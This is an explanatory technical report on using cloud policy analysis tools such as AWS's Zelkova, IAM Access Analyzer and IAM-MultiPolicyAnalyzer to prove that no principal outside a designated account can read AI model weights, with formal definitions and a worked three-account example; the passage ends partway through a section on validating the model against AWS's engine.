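# Can Policy Analysis Tools Prove That No Outside Account Can Read Model Weights?

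## What has to be shown before an account counts as isolated?

Policy analysis tools are programs that work out from a cloud environment's access rules who can use which resources. Examples include IAM Access Analyzer from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Policy Analyzer from Google Cloud, and open-source tools that turn the same kind of rules into a graph and search it for access routes. An AI developer that keeps its model weights in a public cloud can use such a tool to check the narrow claim that nobody outside the account holding the weights can read them. That claim needs a definition before anyone can judge a tool by it, because a loose version can be true of an account from which an outsider could copy every file.

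### Why developers give weights an account of their own

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training, and they encode what the model can do. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the weights avoids that cost. The thief still has to know the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and pay for the computing power to run it, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). With both, the thief can use the model without restriction or monitoring.

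Model weights are easier to defend because they form one digital artifact, terabytes in size, and most uses of a model do not require anyone to read the full set of files. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with research know-how, which sits in source code, documents and people's heads and can leak in a brief conversation. A developer can put weights in one place and count the people who have access to them. Some of the experts RAND interviewed wanted that number cut to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

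OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes storage accounts on Microsoft's Azure cloud that hold research weights, where several people have to approve each grant of access and grants lapse after a set time. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending against the strongest state attackers, goes much further. It puts every system that touches the weights directly, whether for training, inference, fine-tuning or interpretability work, into "Weight Enclaves" inside a network with no outside connection. An account in a public cloud is much less isolated, because its boundary is in software and a policy can open it.

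AWS (2025) describes an account as an isolation boundary for identity and access management, and says that one account cannot access another unless someone explicitly allows it. The nearest equivalent is a project on Google Cloud and a subscription on Azure. Here, "the designated account" means the one account, project or subscription whose principals (the identities in it that can make requests) may read the weights.

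Developers often let outside accounts read model weights on purpose. Yi (2024), in *Secure IAM on AWS with Multi-Account Strategy*, recommends keeping large files such as model parameters in a single source bucket (a storage container on S3, AWS's file service) and letting other accounts fetch them from there, because copies of big files are expensive. Copies are also a security problem because, as RAND points out, a less secure duplicate defeats the protection of the original. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *How to configure cross-account model deployment using Amazon Bedrock Custom Model Import* (2025), a copy of an AWS blog post, describes the same pattern for a model that one account stores and another hosts, and quotes a Salesforce engineer who welcomed being able to leave models where they were. This arrangement is reasonable, but a developer that adopts it gives up isolation from the hosting account.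 Strict isolation requires keeping every reader inside the designated account.

### Principals, roles and policies

The terms here are AWS's, but the other two clouds have rough counterparts. A principal may be a user, a role, or a service account under which a program runs. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, also lists an account's root user and the anonymous caller, who presents no identity. Principals act by sending requests. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) breaks a request down into the principal, an action, a resource and a context. Reading a file from a bucket, for example, is the action `s3:GetObject`. The context is a set of facts about the circumstances, such as the caller's network address.

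More than one person or program can use a role. A principal with the right permission assumes the role, receives temporary credentials, and then acts as the role, with the role's permissions. AWS treats a role as both an identity and a resource, so each role has an identity-based policy that sets out what the role may do and a trust policy that sets out who may assume it. A trust policy can include principals from other accounts, so assuming a role is one of the ordinary ways to get access across an account boundary.

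An administrator attaches an identity-based policy to a principal to define what it may do, and a resource-based policy to a resource to define who may use it. Bucket policies and trust policies are resource-based. At the organization level, where one policy can apply to many accounts, a service control policy (SCP) limits what principals in member accounts can do, and a resource control policy (RCP) limits what anyone, inside or outside the organization, can do with the resources in those accounts. Neither can grant access. AWS counts nine kinds of policy, and at least one of the less familiar ones, the access control list, can let in a principal from another account. A check that covers only bucket policies may miss such a grant.

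AWS denies every request unless a policy explicitly allows it, and an explicit deny overrides any allow. Within one account, according to AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*, an allow in either the identity-based or the resource-based policy is enough. Trust policies and encryption key policies are exceptions, because they must explicitly allow the principal even within a single account. Across accounts, both the identity-based and the resource-based policy must allow the request. AWS's *Cross-account policy evaluation logic* gives the example of Carlos, a developer who tries to save a file to a log bucket in another account. The request fails because his role's policy denies access to every bucket with "log" in its name. His request to the production bucket succeeds because both his role's policy and the bucket's policy allow it.

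### Direct and indirect access

A principal has direct access to the weights if the current policies allow it to read them under its own identity. It has indirect access if it can read them after first gaining the use of at least one other identity. The chain of steps it takes to do this is called an access path.

Indirect access is easy to overlook because each policy along the way may look sensible. *Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking* (Shevrin and Margalit, 2023) gives an example. A bucket of classified files has a policy that lets roles with names beginning `dept1/` read it and denies everyone else. A role called `dept2/Admin` can manage other roles under `dept2/`, but not itself. An attacker who has stolen the credentials of `dept2/Admin` creates a new role under `dept2/`, gives it full storage permissions, assumes it, deletes the bucket policy, and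 reads the files. `dept2/Admin` initially had no permission to read the bucket, and a search of the bucket policy for unwanted names would have found none.

Isolation has to exclude both kinds of access. Let D be the set of principals in the designated account and O the set of objects stored there that contain weights. Let read(q, o, c) be true when the cloud would let principal q read object o in a request with context c. Write p → q when p can gain the use of q in at least one context, by role assumption or by any other means, and p →* q when p can get to q in any number of such steps, including none. The designated account is isolated if

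∀ p ∉ D, ∀ q, ∀ o ∈ O, ∀ c : (p →* q) ⇒ ¬ read(q, o, c)

The formula requires that no principal outside the account can read any object in any context, either directly or through another identity it can obtain. Direct access is the case of zero steps, where q is p, and indirect access takes one or more steps. The identity q can be inside the account. Principals in D are allowed to read the weights, because that is the purpose of the account, so the property fails if an outsider can become one of them. A flawless bucket policy is therefore not enough, because the arrows depend on trust policies and other settings that the bucket policy does not contain.

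"Outside" in this definition means outside the account, so another account in the same company counts as outside. This matters because IAM Access Analyzer lets its user set the boundary around either one account or a whole organization, as AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings* explains. *Block Public Access* (2020), a paper on a tool of the same name, formally defines a similar property called "Trust Safety", which a policy has if it admits only trusted principals and so keeps out the general public. Isolation limits the trusted principals to those in one account and also covers the chains.

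Two parts of the formula, the contexts and the arrows, are hard to pin down. The contexts should be only those that can occur. If a bucket policy admits only requests from a private network that no outsider can enter, a checker that allows for every imaginable context will report access that no outsider has. The arrows can change as an attacker moves along them, because some steps, such as the deletion of the bucket policy above, change the rules. To handle this, Shevrin and Margalit model the organization and the attacker as a state that each action alters. They also point out that an attacker may have to give up some permissions to gain others, so it is not safe to assume that permissions only accumulate.

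Encryption adds a condition to read(q, o, c). If an object is encrypted under a key in AWS's Key Management Service (KMS), a principal needs permission both to fetch the object and to decrypt with the key. Barking Iguana's *Cross-Account S3 With Customer-Managed KMS* describes a cross-account read as involving two separate policies on the resource side, one on the bucket and one on the key. AWS's *Cross-account access to Amazon S3 bucket for custom model import jobs*, which explains how to load a model from another account's bucket, treats a bucket encrypted under a customer's own key as a separate case. So a key can keep an outsider out even when the bucket policy has a mistake, and a checker that ignores keys will raise some false alarms. A key helps much less against indirect access, because an outsider who acts as a role with permission to use the key can also decrypt with it.

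### Proofs, tests and two kinds of error

An administrator can test for access by logging in as a principal outside the account and requesting a file. If AWS returns the file, the account is not isolated. A refusal shows only that AWS denied that one request. For instance, an example policy in the AWS documentation allows a user to read a bucket of confidential data only after signing in with multi-factor authentication. A test without the second factor would be refused, even though the same user could read the data after signing in with it.

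There are too many possible requests to test them all. For a single file, every possible twelve-digit account number paired with every IPv4 address that a call could come from makes about 4 × 10²¹ combinations. Barnett and colleagues report that AWS's authorization engine handles about one billion authorizations a second. At that rate, testing every combination would take some 136,000 years, and that leaves out role names, times of day and everything else that a condition can mention.

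A proof covers all requests at once. Analysts usually use an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values can satisfy a given formula about strings, numbers and similar things. They translate the policies into a formula, add the statement that an outsider reads an object, and have the solver look for values that satisfy both. Any values it finds describe a counterexample, a specific request that breaks the rule. If it proves there are none, no request in the model breaks the rule. *CloudSec* (2023) applies this method to rules such as one that gives data scientists the training datasets but not the code repositories, and Zelkova, the reasoning engine behind IAM Access Analyzer, applies it to AWS policies. For chains of steps, Shevrin and Margalit use model checking, a related technique that explores every state a modelled system can reach. It produces either a list of the attacker's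 steps or a proof that no such sequence exists in the model.

These tools check a model of the cloud, and a checker is sound if it never reports isolation when that model allows access. A program that always answered "access possible" would be sound. It is harder to be sound and still report isolation where it exists. Soundness in this sense also doesn't guarantee that the model matches the real cloud. Barnett and colleagues use the word for that match as well, and they show that one plausible way of combining the results for single policies gives "deny" for a request that AWS would allow.

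A false negative is real access that a tool fails to report, and a false positive is reported access that does not exist. A false positive usually wastes a few hours of someone's time, although users will stop reading the reports if a tool produces hundreds of false positives. A false negative creates no immediate work, but it leaves the route open and gives the people responsible a reason to stop looking for it. For model weights, a false negative is much worse, because a developer cannot recall a stolen copy the way it can replace a stolen password.

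A sound checker can still produce false negatives when the model leaves something out. Shevrin and Margalit say that their checker cannot find an exploit that nobody has put into the model, and that some exploits may be unknown to researchers. According to teaching slides from UC Davis (2026), anyone who relies on a formally verified program trusts that the proof has no errors (theorem provers have bugs too), that its preconditions hold where the program runs, that the executable does what the source code specifies, and that the hardware works. For cloud policies, the preconditions matter most. The policies analyzed must be the ones in force, and the arrows in the model must include every way one identity can gain the use of another.

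### The example: three accounts

This report uses the same small example for every tool. A developer has one AWS organization with three accounts. WEIGHTS is the designated account, TRAINING runs the training jobs, and CORPORATE holds the company's everyday systems, including the service that builds its software.

| Name | Kind | Account | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| `model-weights` | bucket | WEIGHTS | admits only `loader` |
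| `loader` | role | WEIGHTS | trust policy admits `build` |
| `build` | role | CORPORATE | identity-based policy allows it to assume `loader` |
| `engineer` | user | CORPORATE | can run code as `build` |

The entry for the bucket covers identity-based policies as well as the bucket policy. An identity-based policy inside WEIGHTS could grant access to the bucket on its own, so "only `loader`" means that no other principal in WEIGHTS has such a policy either. The last row may represent something as ordinary as `engineer` editing a script that the build service then runs with the credentials of `build`. No organization-level policy restricts any of these requests.

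A faulty variant adds a statement to the bucket policy that admits every principal in the organization. An administrator might add such a statement to avoid listing accounts one by one. A principal in TRAINING or CORPORATE would still need its own identity-based policy allowing it to read the bucket, as with any cross-account read.

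## How does AWS's reasoning engine work out what one policy allows?

A careful reader would probably notice that the faulty bucket policy admits the whole organization, but policies in real use can be harder to check. They can run to hundreds of lines, and a statement near the end can cancel one near the beginning. AWS built Zelkova to work out what a policy allows without relying on a person to read it carefully. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes how Zelkova translates a policy into a formula for SMT solvers. The method covers one policy at a time, and combining several is a separate problem.

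### From a policy to a formula

An AWS policy is a list of statements in no particular order. Each statement has an effect (allow or deny), a list of principals, a list of actions, a list of resources and, optionally, some conditions. Zelkova describes a request with variables: p for the principal, a for the action, r for the resource, and one more for each fact that a condition mentions. It turns each statement S into a formula that is true for exactly the requests that the statement matches:

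S = (p = p₁ ∨ p = p₂ ∨ …) ∧ (a = a₁ ∨ …) ∧ (r = r₁ ∨ …) ∧ (every condition holds)

The symbol ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". To match a statement, a request must match at least one of the listed principals, one of the actions and one of the resources, and satisfy every condition. A condition normally holds if the request contains the fact being tested and its value passes the test.

Zelkova then joins the allow statements A₁, A₂ and so on, and excludes whatever the deny statements D₁, D₂ and so on match:

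policy = (A₁ ∨ A₂ ∨ …) ∧ ¬(D₁ ∨ D₂ ∨ …)

The symbol ¬ means "not". The formula reproduces AWS's rules. A deny overrides any allow, and if no allow statement matches, the first bracket is false and AWS refuses the request.

Most of the difficulty is in the text patterns. In a policy, `*` stands for any number of characters and `?` for exactly one. Zelkova breaks a simple pattern into tests on the beginning, middle and end of a string, so `cs2*/Exam*` becomes "begins with `cs2` and contains `/Exam`". The pattern `ab*bc` becomes "begins with `ab` and ends with `bc`", but the string `abc` passes both tests without matching the pattern, so Zelkova explicitly excludes that string. The approach fails for patterns with more wildcards, such as `a*b*c*d`, because separate "contains" tests for `b` and `c` don't enforce their order. For patterns with a `?` or more than two `*`, Zelkova uses regular expressions,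 a more general notation for text patterns that is harder for solvers to handle.

Zelkova treats network addresses as strings of bits. A condition that allows the range 11.22.33.0/24 checks only the first 24 bits of the caller's address, and one that allows 11.22.0.0/16 checks only the first 16. A solver can then prove, without listing any addresses, that every request satisfying the narrower condition also satisfies the broader one.

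### The example's bucket policy

To keep the formulas short, write each principal as its account followed by its name. The normal policy on `model-weights` has one statement, which allows `loader` to read:

N = (p = "WEIGHTS/loader") ∧ (a = "s3:GetObject") ∧ (r begins with "model-weights/")

To test whether this policy admits anybody from outside WEIGHTS, add the statement that the principal's account is not WEIGHTS:

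N ∧ ¬(p begins with "WEIGHTS/")

This has no solution because N fixes p as "WEIGHTS/loader", and the added part forbids any p that begins with "WEIGHTS/". The contradiction doesn't depend on the file, the time of day or the caller's network.

The faulty variant has a second allow statement. It lists `*` as the principal, which puts no limit on p, and has a condition on the caller's organization, here called `o-lab`:

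F = (a = "s3:GetObject") ∧ (r begins with "model-weights/") ∧ (org exists) ∧ (org = "o-lab")

The formula for the solver is now

(N ∨ F) ∧ ¬(p begins with "WEIGHTS/")

and it has a solution: p = "TRAINING/job", a = "s3:GetObject", r = "model-weights/part-001", org = "o-lab". This makes N false and F true, and one true allow statement is enough. The solution describes a concrete request that the bucket policy would let through.

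Some solutions may describe requests that cannot happen. According to *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control Policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024), each elementary test in Zelkova's encoding of a statement concerns a single variable. Such a formula does not tie a principal to its organization, so unless a separate rule does, a solver could also return a false positive that pairs a stranger's account with org = "o-lab".

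An administrator could repair the faulty variant by deleting F or by adding a deny statement for every principal outside WEIGHTS. The deny statement adds "p begins with WEIGHTS/" to the formula, which contradicts the formula's last part, so no solution remains. The Amazon Science post *Custom policy checks help democratize automated reasoning* describes a similar pair of policies. One lets everyone upload to a bucket, and the solver produces an outside account as a counterexample. The other adds a deny statement for all accounts but one, and the solver proves that no outside account has access. Both contain the text `"Principal": "*"`, so a script that searches policies for that text would flag both.

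### Comparing two policies

Zelkova works by comparing two policies to determine whether the first allows anything that the second does not. Backes and colleagues illustrate this with a university's storage bucket. Policy X lets students read an exam and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. Policy Y lets everyone read everything in the course folder and then denies students the answers. Y allows every request that X allows, so X is no more permissive than Y. Y also allows requests that X does not, because it lets anyone in the world except the students read the answers. For any pair, Zelkova reports whether the first policy is less permissive than the second, more permissive, equivalent or incomparable.

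This makes it possible to write a security rule as a policy. An administrator of `model-weights` could write a boundary policy that allows reads only to principals in WEIGHTS and allows every other action to everyone, so that the comparison tests only reads. The administrator uses this policy only for the comparison and doesn't attach it to a bucket. If the real bucket policy is no more permissive than the boundary, it lets no outsider read.

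AWS announced two checks of this kind for IAM Access Analyzer at its 2023 re:Invent conference. CheckNoNewAccess compares an edited policy with the old version by searching for a solution to

P_new ∧ ¬P_old

which would be a request that the new version allows and the old one refused. If an administrator replaced the normal bucket policy with the faulty variant, the request from TRAINING would be a solution and the check would fail. The old version is the only standard, however. If it was already faulty, a new version with the same fault passes. The other check, CheckAccessNotGranted, takes a list of critical permissions, such as deleting a bucket, and searches for any request that uses one of them. When a check fails, as Amazon Science explains, Zelkova solves further formulas to find which statement is responsible, so the developer gets the number of a statement to look at.

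### Hard formulas and timeouts

Wildcards make Zelkova's problem PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input. In principle, even a short policy could take impractically long to analyze, but real policies are rarely that hard. When Backes and colleagues timed one million randomly selected questions, Zelkova answered 99% of them within 160 milliseconds, including the time to read the policies and build the formula.

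Zelkova runs several solvers in parallel and takes the first answer. In 2018 these were the general-purpose solvers Z3 and CVC4, and Z3AUTOMATA, an extension of Z3 that AWS wrote for text patterns. AWS needed the third because the other two sometimes never finish on questions that look easy. For example, neither could determine whether any string matches `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`. No string does, because the first pattern requires four `b`s after the `a` and the second requires only three. Z3AUTOMATA was the fastest solver on 525 of a million formulas that had a solution, and on none of a million that had no solution. But Zelkova receives so many questions that rare cases come up often, and in many of those 525 the other solvers would not have finished.

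Taking the first answer makes Zelkova fast, but a bug in whichever solver finishes first can produce a wrong result. If a solver reports a solution, anyone can check it by substituting the values into the formula. A result in favour of isolation is always "no solution", which is much harder to check because the evidence has to be a proof that covers every case.

If every solver runs out of time, or the policy contains something that Zelkova cannot translate, Zelkova returns "unknown", and the effect depends on the service that called it. *A billion SMT queries a day* (Rungta, 2022), an edited keynote by AWS's director of applied science for identity, explains that S3 Block Public Access treats a bucket as public when the solver times out. This is cautious, but it can lock out legitimate users. AWS ran into the problem when it tried to replace CVC4 with its successor, cvc5. On a test set of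 about 15,000 queries with a 30-second limit, cvc5 solved some queries that CVC4 could not, but timed out on others that CVC4 had solved. A customer whose policy caused one of these new timeouts would have lost access to a bucket without having changed anything. The cause was a disabled rewrite rule in cvc5. Even after cvc5's developers re-enabled the rule, CVC4 was twice as fast on many of the easier queries, so AWS kept both.

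A developer that builds its own checks on an SMT solver has to make the same choice, and for model weights it has to treat an "unknown" result as a failure.

### From yes or no to a list of who has access

To use an engine that answers only yes or no, users have to specify what the policy ought to allow, and most cannot write that in formal logic. In *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies*, Backes, Berrueco and colleagues replaced the question "is this policy correct?" with "who has access?". Their method produces a short list of findings, and the user only has to decide whether each one is intended. It has powered IAM Access Analyzer since the service launched on December 2, 2019.

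Listing every request that a policy allows would be as hopeless as testing every request. But a policy mentions only a few values, and it treats all the values it doesn't mention alike. The paper's example is a policy that allows requests from two private networks, `vpc-a` and `vpc-b`, and from the organization `o-2`, but denies requests from `vpc-b` unless they come from the organization `o-1`. Only nine kinds of request matter:

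| Network | From `o-1` | From `o-2` | From any other organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| `vpc-a` | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| `vpc-b` | allowed | denied | denied |
| any other | denied | allowed | denied |

Zelkova could check all nine combinations and report the five that the policy allows. That list would be correct but longer than it needs to be, because the top row can be described as "anyone on `vpc-a`". The number of combinations would also grow quickly with more fields. Stratified predicate abstraction therefore starts from the broadest description and narrows it only when necessary. For each description, Zelkova checks whether the policy allows some request that fits it but fits none of its narrower versions. If so, the description becomes a finding; otherwise, the algorithm moves on to the narrower versions.

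Here the broadest description is "any network, any organization". The only requests that fit it and no narrower description are those in the bottom right cell, which the policy denies, so the algorithm tries `vpc-a`, `vpc-b`, `o-1` and `o-2` separately. `vpc-a` becomes a finding because the policy allows its requests even from unlisted organizations, and `o-2` becomes one because the policy allows its requests even from unlisted networks. `vpc-b` and `o-1` fail on their own, which leaves only the combination of the two uncovered. The policy allows that combination, so it becomes the third and last finding, after six queries in total.

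The finding for `o-2` is slightly too broad, since it includes requests from `vpc-b`, which the policy denies. But Backes, Berrueco and colleagues prove that the findings together cover every request the policy allows, so a user who is happy with each finding can be happy with the whole policy.

For the normal policy on `model-weights`, the method gives a single finding, `loader`. For the faulty variant, it adds "any principal in `o-lab`". The method doesn't require anyone to write the condition "the account is not WEIGHTS", but whoever reads the second finding must remember that TRAINING and CORPORATE belong to `o-lab`. IAM Access Analyzer also filters the findings by the zone of trust its user has chosen.

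To test the algorithm, Backes and colleagues drew 1,387 policies at random from a collection in real use. They discarded those with fewer than ten possible findings, leaving 165, with a median length of 91 lines. The algorithm took less than 430 milliseconds per finding on all but one policy, which took 2.3 seconds per finding. For 64% of the policies, the list had at most a fifth as many entries as there were possible findings. The algorithm had to run queries for 22% of the possible findings on the median policy, and for all of them on 15% of policies. The researchers had no earlier tool to compare it with, and they did not test whether people who read the lists make better decisions about access.

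The volume of queries has grown a lot. Backes and colleagues report that in 2018 AWS services called Zelkova between a few million and tens of millions of times a day. By 2022, Rungta put the figure at a billion SMT queries a day. The University of Washington's undated *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers* gives about a billion calls a day for cvc5 alone, but this includes other uses at Amazon, such as checking natural-language text against an organization's rules. The units also differ, since one call to Zelkova can start several solvers and one list of findings takes several queries. Still, AWS clearly has the capacity to repeat the analysis whenever a customer edits a policy.

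### When a policy counts as public

Block Public Access has to work with one click, so it can't require customers to list whom they trust. AWS assumes that a customer trusts any particular accounts, networks or users named in the policy. The tool removes the parts of the policy that admit only these trusted parties. *Block Public Access* calls what is left the residual policy. If the residual policy allows any request, the original policy is public.

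AWS gives the example of a policy that allows everybody and then denies everyone outside one organization. The tool reports that this policy is not public because it infers that the customer trusts the organization and finds no other access. The faulty variant on `model-weights` would pass for the same reason, as would a bucket policy that named a single account belonging to a competitor. A "not public" result is therefore not evidence that only the designated account can read the weights.

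Network addresses made it harder to define "public". One company may own a whole block such as 19.0.0.0/8, which contains 2²⁴ (16,777,216) addresses, so a policy that admits many addresses isn't necessarily public. But a policy could also admit the entire internet by listing hundreds of such blocks. D'Antoni and colleagues report that, after talking to customers, AWS decided to call a policy public if it admits more than 2²⁴ addresses once the tool has removed the other trusted parts. A bucket policy that lets anyone read from 19.0.0.0/8 admits exactly 2²⁴ addresses, so it doesn't count as public.

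Standard SMT solvers find solutions but do not count them, so the paper sorts addresses into classes that the policy treats identically. The solver tests one address from each class, and if the policy allows that address, the whole class counts toward the total. The paper's example policy allows a user called Alice from 14.0.0.0/7 and a user called Bob from 20.0.0.0/7, but denies everyone in 14.0.0.0/8. Usernames don't count as trusted, because AWS doesn't assign them and anyone can call a user Alice. The three classes are 14.0.0.0/8, which the policy blocks; 15.0.0.0/8, with 2²⁴ addresses; and 20.0.0.0/7, with 2²⁵. The total is about 50 million, so the policy is public.

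A second version of the method works out in advance which combinations of classes would exceed the limit, so the solver doesn't need to do arithmetic. This lets Zelkova use NFA2SAT, a newer solver that handles text patterns but not arithmetic. D'Antoni and colleagues tried both versions on 700,000 policies that contain network addresses, with a three-second timeout. The version without arithmetic timed out on 7 policies and the other on 13. NFA2SAT was the fastest solver for about 15% of the policies.

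### Is a proof more than the problem needs?

*Stop Guessing and Start Proving* (2022), a talk at the cloud security conference fwd:cloudsec, used examples of policy reasoning to argue that Zelkova's formal guarantees are "likely unnecessary for the problem space". The speaker, an undergraduate researcher at UCLA, had helped build a simplified version of Zelkova based on the 2018 paper. The talk's abstract also points out that a verification is only as strong as its specification, and that Zelkova's way of comparing policies makes broad specifications hard to write. The talk still encouraged people to adopt formal methods while staying realistic about their value.

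AWS's papers give considerable support to the first point. *Block Public Access* reports that the tool can usually reach an answer from the form of the policy, without calling a solver. In D'Antoni and colleagues' tests of address counting, simplification alone resolved about two thirds of the policies. Backes and colleagues sampled 1,387 policies for their work on findings and left 88% out of the evaluation as too simple. The 2018 paper by Backes and colleagues says that when a formula has no solution, the reason has always been a conflict between simple text constraints. A well-written script could probably find most of those conflicts.

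But a script has to recognize the policies it can't handle, and those can look harmless. The 2018 paper describes a message queue policy that lets anyone send a message if it comes from a source called `mytopic`. With the operator `ArnEquals`, only `mytopic` can send. With `ForAllValues:ArnEquals`, AWS interprets the condition as "if the request has a source, the source is `mytopic`". A request without a source passes, so anyone can send messages to the queue. A script that looks for a wildcard principal with no condition would miss this, because the policy has a condition that names the right source. Many human reviewers would miss it too. Zelkova's check catches it because the formula includes the case in which the source is absent.

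A proof is easier to justify for a bucket of model weights than for every one of the millions of policies in a public cloud, because the check usually takes less than a second and a single missed statement could mean the permanent loss of the weights. Other organizations have built similar tools. *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification* (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, 2023) describes a system that Stedi built on Z3 to help show that no Stedi account or employee can access customers' data, which is close to the property a developer wants for its weights. According to Datadog Security Labs (2022), two researchers from WithSecure released IAMSpy, an open-source tool that builds on Zelkova's ideas, at a 2022 conference.

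The talk's point about specifications is harder to answer. Rungta accepts that a correct answer depends on the right question, and says that AWS has its services supply the questions. That works if the service's question is also the customer's, but Block Public Access would pass the faulty variant. A developer can instead write its own rule, and "no principal outside WEIGHTS may read" takes only one line. But that rule doesn't cover, for example, changing a file's access control list, which could let an outsider grant itself read access if the bucket has such lists switched on. The rule also covers only the identity that makes the final request. The solver's result is correct that the normal bucket policy admits nobody from outside WEIGHTS, but `engineer` can still read the weights by running code as `build` and assuming `loader`.

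## How are policies from several accounts combined into one answer?

To read from `model-weights`, a role in TRAINING needs permission from two policies, one written by the administrators of WEIGHTS and one by those of TRAINING. Translating each policy correctly with Zelkova is not enough to determine whether AWS would allow the read. Barnett and colleagues therefore built IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer on top of Zelkova. It combines all the policies that bear on a request, following the same steps as AWS's authorization engine, the program that allows or denies real requests.

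### Why "and" and "or" give wrong answers

Barnett and colleagues show that running Zelkova on each policy and joining the results with "and" fails, even though both policies must allow a cross-account request. In their example, a role called `Ace` in account 111 tries to read a file from the bucket `Photo` in account 222. The bucket has a policy in two of their three cases, and that policy allows account 111 as a whole without mentioning `Ace`.

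| Case | Identity-based policy of `Ace` | Bucket policy of `Photo` | Zelkova's results for `Ace` | AWS's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | allows account 111 | deny, deny | deny |
| B | allows the read | none | allow, deny | deny |
| C | allows the read | allows account 111 | allow, deny | allow |

In case C, the bucket's owner has given permission to the account, and the account's administrator has passed it on to `Ace`. This is called delegation. Zelkova misses it because it translates the bucket policy into the exact test p = "111", which fails when the request has p = "111/Ace".

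Joining the results with "and" gives "deny" in case C, which is a false negative. Joining them with "or" gets case C right but gives "allow" in case B. Zelkova's two results are the same in cases B and C, but AWS's decisions differ, so any rule that uses only those results must be wrong in one of the cases.

Combining the policies with "or" would never miss a cross-account read, because such a read always needs an allow in the identity-based policy. But it would also report every role, in any account, with an "allow everything" policy as a reader of `model-weights`.

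A correct method must also distinguish explicit denies from implicit ones. An explicit deny is final, but if no statement in a policy matches the request, the deny is only implicit and another policy may still grant access. Suppose a bucket policy allows a read by a role in the bucket's own account, but the role's identity-based policy explicitly denies it. AWS refuses the request. If the identity-based policy had no matching statement, the bucket policy alone would be enough to allow the read.

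### Asking about the role and then about its account

Barnett and colleagues give a simplified version of the engine's algorithm for cross-account requests. AWS refuses the request if the bucket policy explicitly denies the role or its account, or if the identity-based policy explicitly denies the role. Otherwise, AWS allows the request if the identity-based policy allows the role and the bucket policy allows either the role or its account.

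Let I(x) be true when the identity-based policy allows the request with x as the principal, let R(x) be true when the resource-based policy does, and let D be true when there is an explicit deny. Then

allowed = ¬D ∧ I(role) ∧ (R(role) ∨ R(account))

Case A fails because I(role) is false. Case B fails because R is false for both the role and the account. Case C succeeds because I(role) and R(account) are both true.

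R appears twice because the method evaluates the same bucket policy for two different principals. IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer does this by writing a short program, in a language designed for the purpose, that calls Zelkova three times. The first call asks whether the identity-based policy allows `111/Ace`, the second whether the bucket policy allows `111/Ace`, and the third whether the bucket policy allows `111`. The third call counts only if the requester is a kind of principal that can receive permissions from its account, such as a user or a role. In case C, the part of the formula that deals with the bucket's principals becomes

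("111/Ace" = "111") ∨ ("111" = "111")

which is true because of its second half. Some principals, such as the temporary session of an assumed role, receive permissions through more than one step, and the tool supports those chains too. They are different from access paths, because the requester keeps its own identity throughout.

The tool combines the policies' formulas before solving them, so a single request has to satisfy all the policies. Suppose an identity-based policy allows reads only from one company network and the bucket policy allows them only from another. If the tool solved each formula separately, it would find an allowed read for each policy but miss that no read satisfies both, because a request comes from only one address.

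Delegation matters for model weights because it lets another account's administrators choose the readers. If the policy on `model-weights` named the account TRAINING, a comparison with a policy that admits only WEIGHTS would rightly fail, since TRAINING is an outside account. The combined formula also identifies which roles in TRAINING can use the grant, but an administrator there could add another reader the next day without changing the bucket policy. The faulty variant, which admits everyone in the organization, lets administrators in both of the other accounts do the same.

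The same method can check whether one role can assume another. For a request from `build` to assume `loader`, the action is `sts:AssumeRole`, the resource is `loader`, and the resource-based policy is `loader`'s trust policy. Both I(build) and R(build) are true, so AWS allows the request. This establishes one arrow of an access path. Finding the whole path requires repeating the check for every pair of roles and connecting the results.

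### Policies that can only take access away

SCPs and RCPs limit access across whole accounts. A permissions boundary does the same for a single user or role, by setting the most that the user or role may do. According to AWS, the engine first looks for an explicit deny in every policy that applies, and then checks that each of these limits allows the request. For a role in another account, the formula becomes

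allowed = ¬D ∧ SCP ∧ RCP ∧ PB ∧ I(role) ∧ (R(role) ∨ R(account))

Here SCP, RCP and PB are each true if the limits of that kind allow the request, or if there are none. A session policy, which can be attached when requesting temporary credentials, would add another such term. These terms can only restrict access, so a checker that ignores them can overstate cross-account access but never understate it.

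An SCP restricts only the principals of the accounts it covers, so an SCP on WEIGHTS does not restrict a role in TRAINING. An RCP on WEIGHTS that denied reads to all outside principals would fix the faulty variant, but it would not stop `build`, which assumes the `loader` role and then reads the files as a member of WEIGHTS. To block that route, the RCP would also have to deny outsiders permission to assume roles in WEIGHTS, which would end any legitimate use that `build` makes of `loader`.

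SCPs are easy to get wrong when written by hand. *IAM Policy Simulator has migrated to the IAM console with added features* (Akaike, 2026) points out that a request needs an allow at each level of the organization. An SCP that contains only a deny statement will therefore block everything if it is the only SCP at its level. This cannot happen with RCPs, because AWS automatically attaches one that allows everything, and administrators cannot remove it.

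Within a single account, a bucket policy can sometimes override a permissions boundary. Suppose an administrator in WEIGHTS tries to stop `loader` from reading the weights by giving it a boundary that doesn't include reading. The boundary works if the bucket policy grants access to the role itself, but not if it grants access to a particular session of the role, because AWS lets a session grant override an implicit deny in a boundary. The boundary also fails if the bucket policy lists everyone as the principal and then picks out `loader` with a condition. An explicit deny works in all of these cases, so it is the safer way to protect the weights.

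### Does the model match the real engine?

A proof about the combined formula is useful only if AWS's engine makes the same decisions. Barnett and colleagues compared their model with the engine's Java code and with a third program, which they wrote from AWS's public documentation. They ran all three on the same sets of policies and requests and looked for differences in their decisions.

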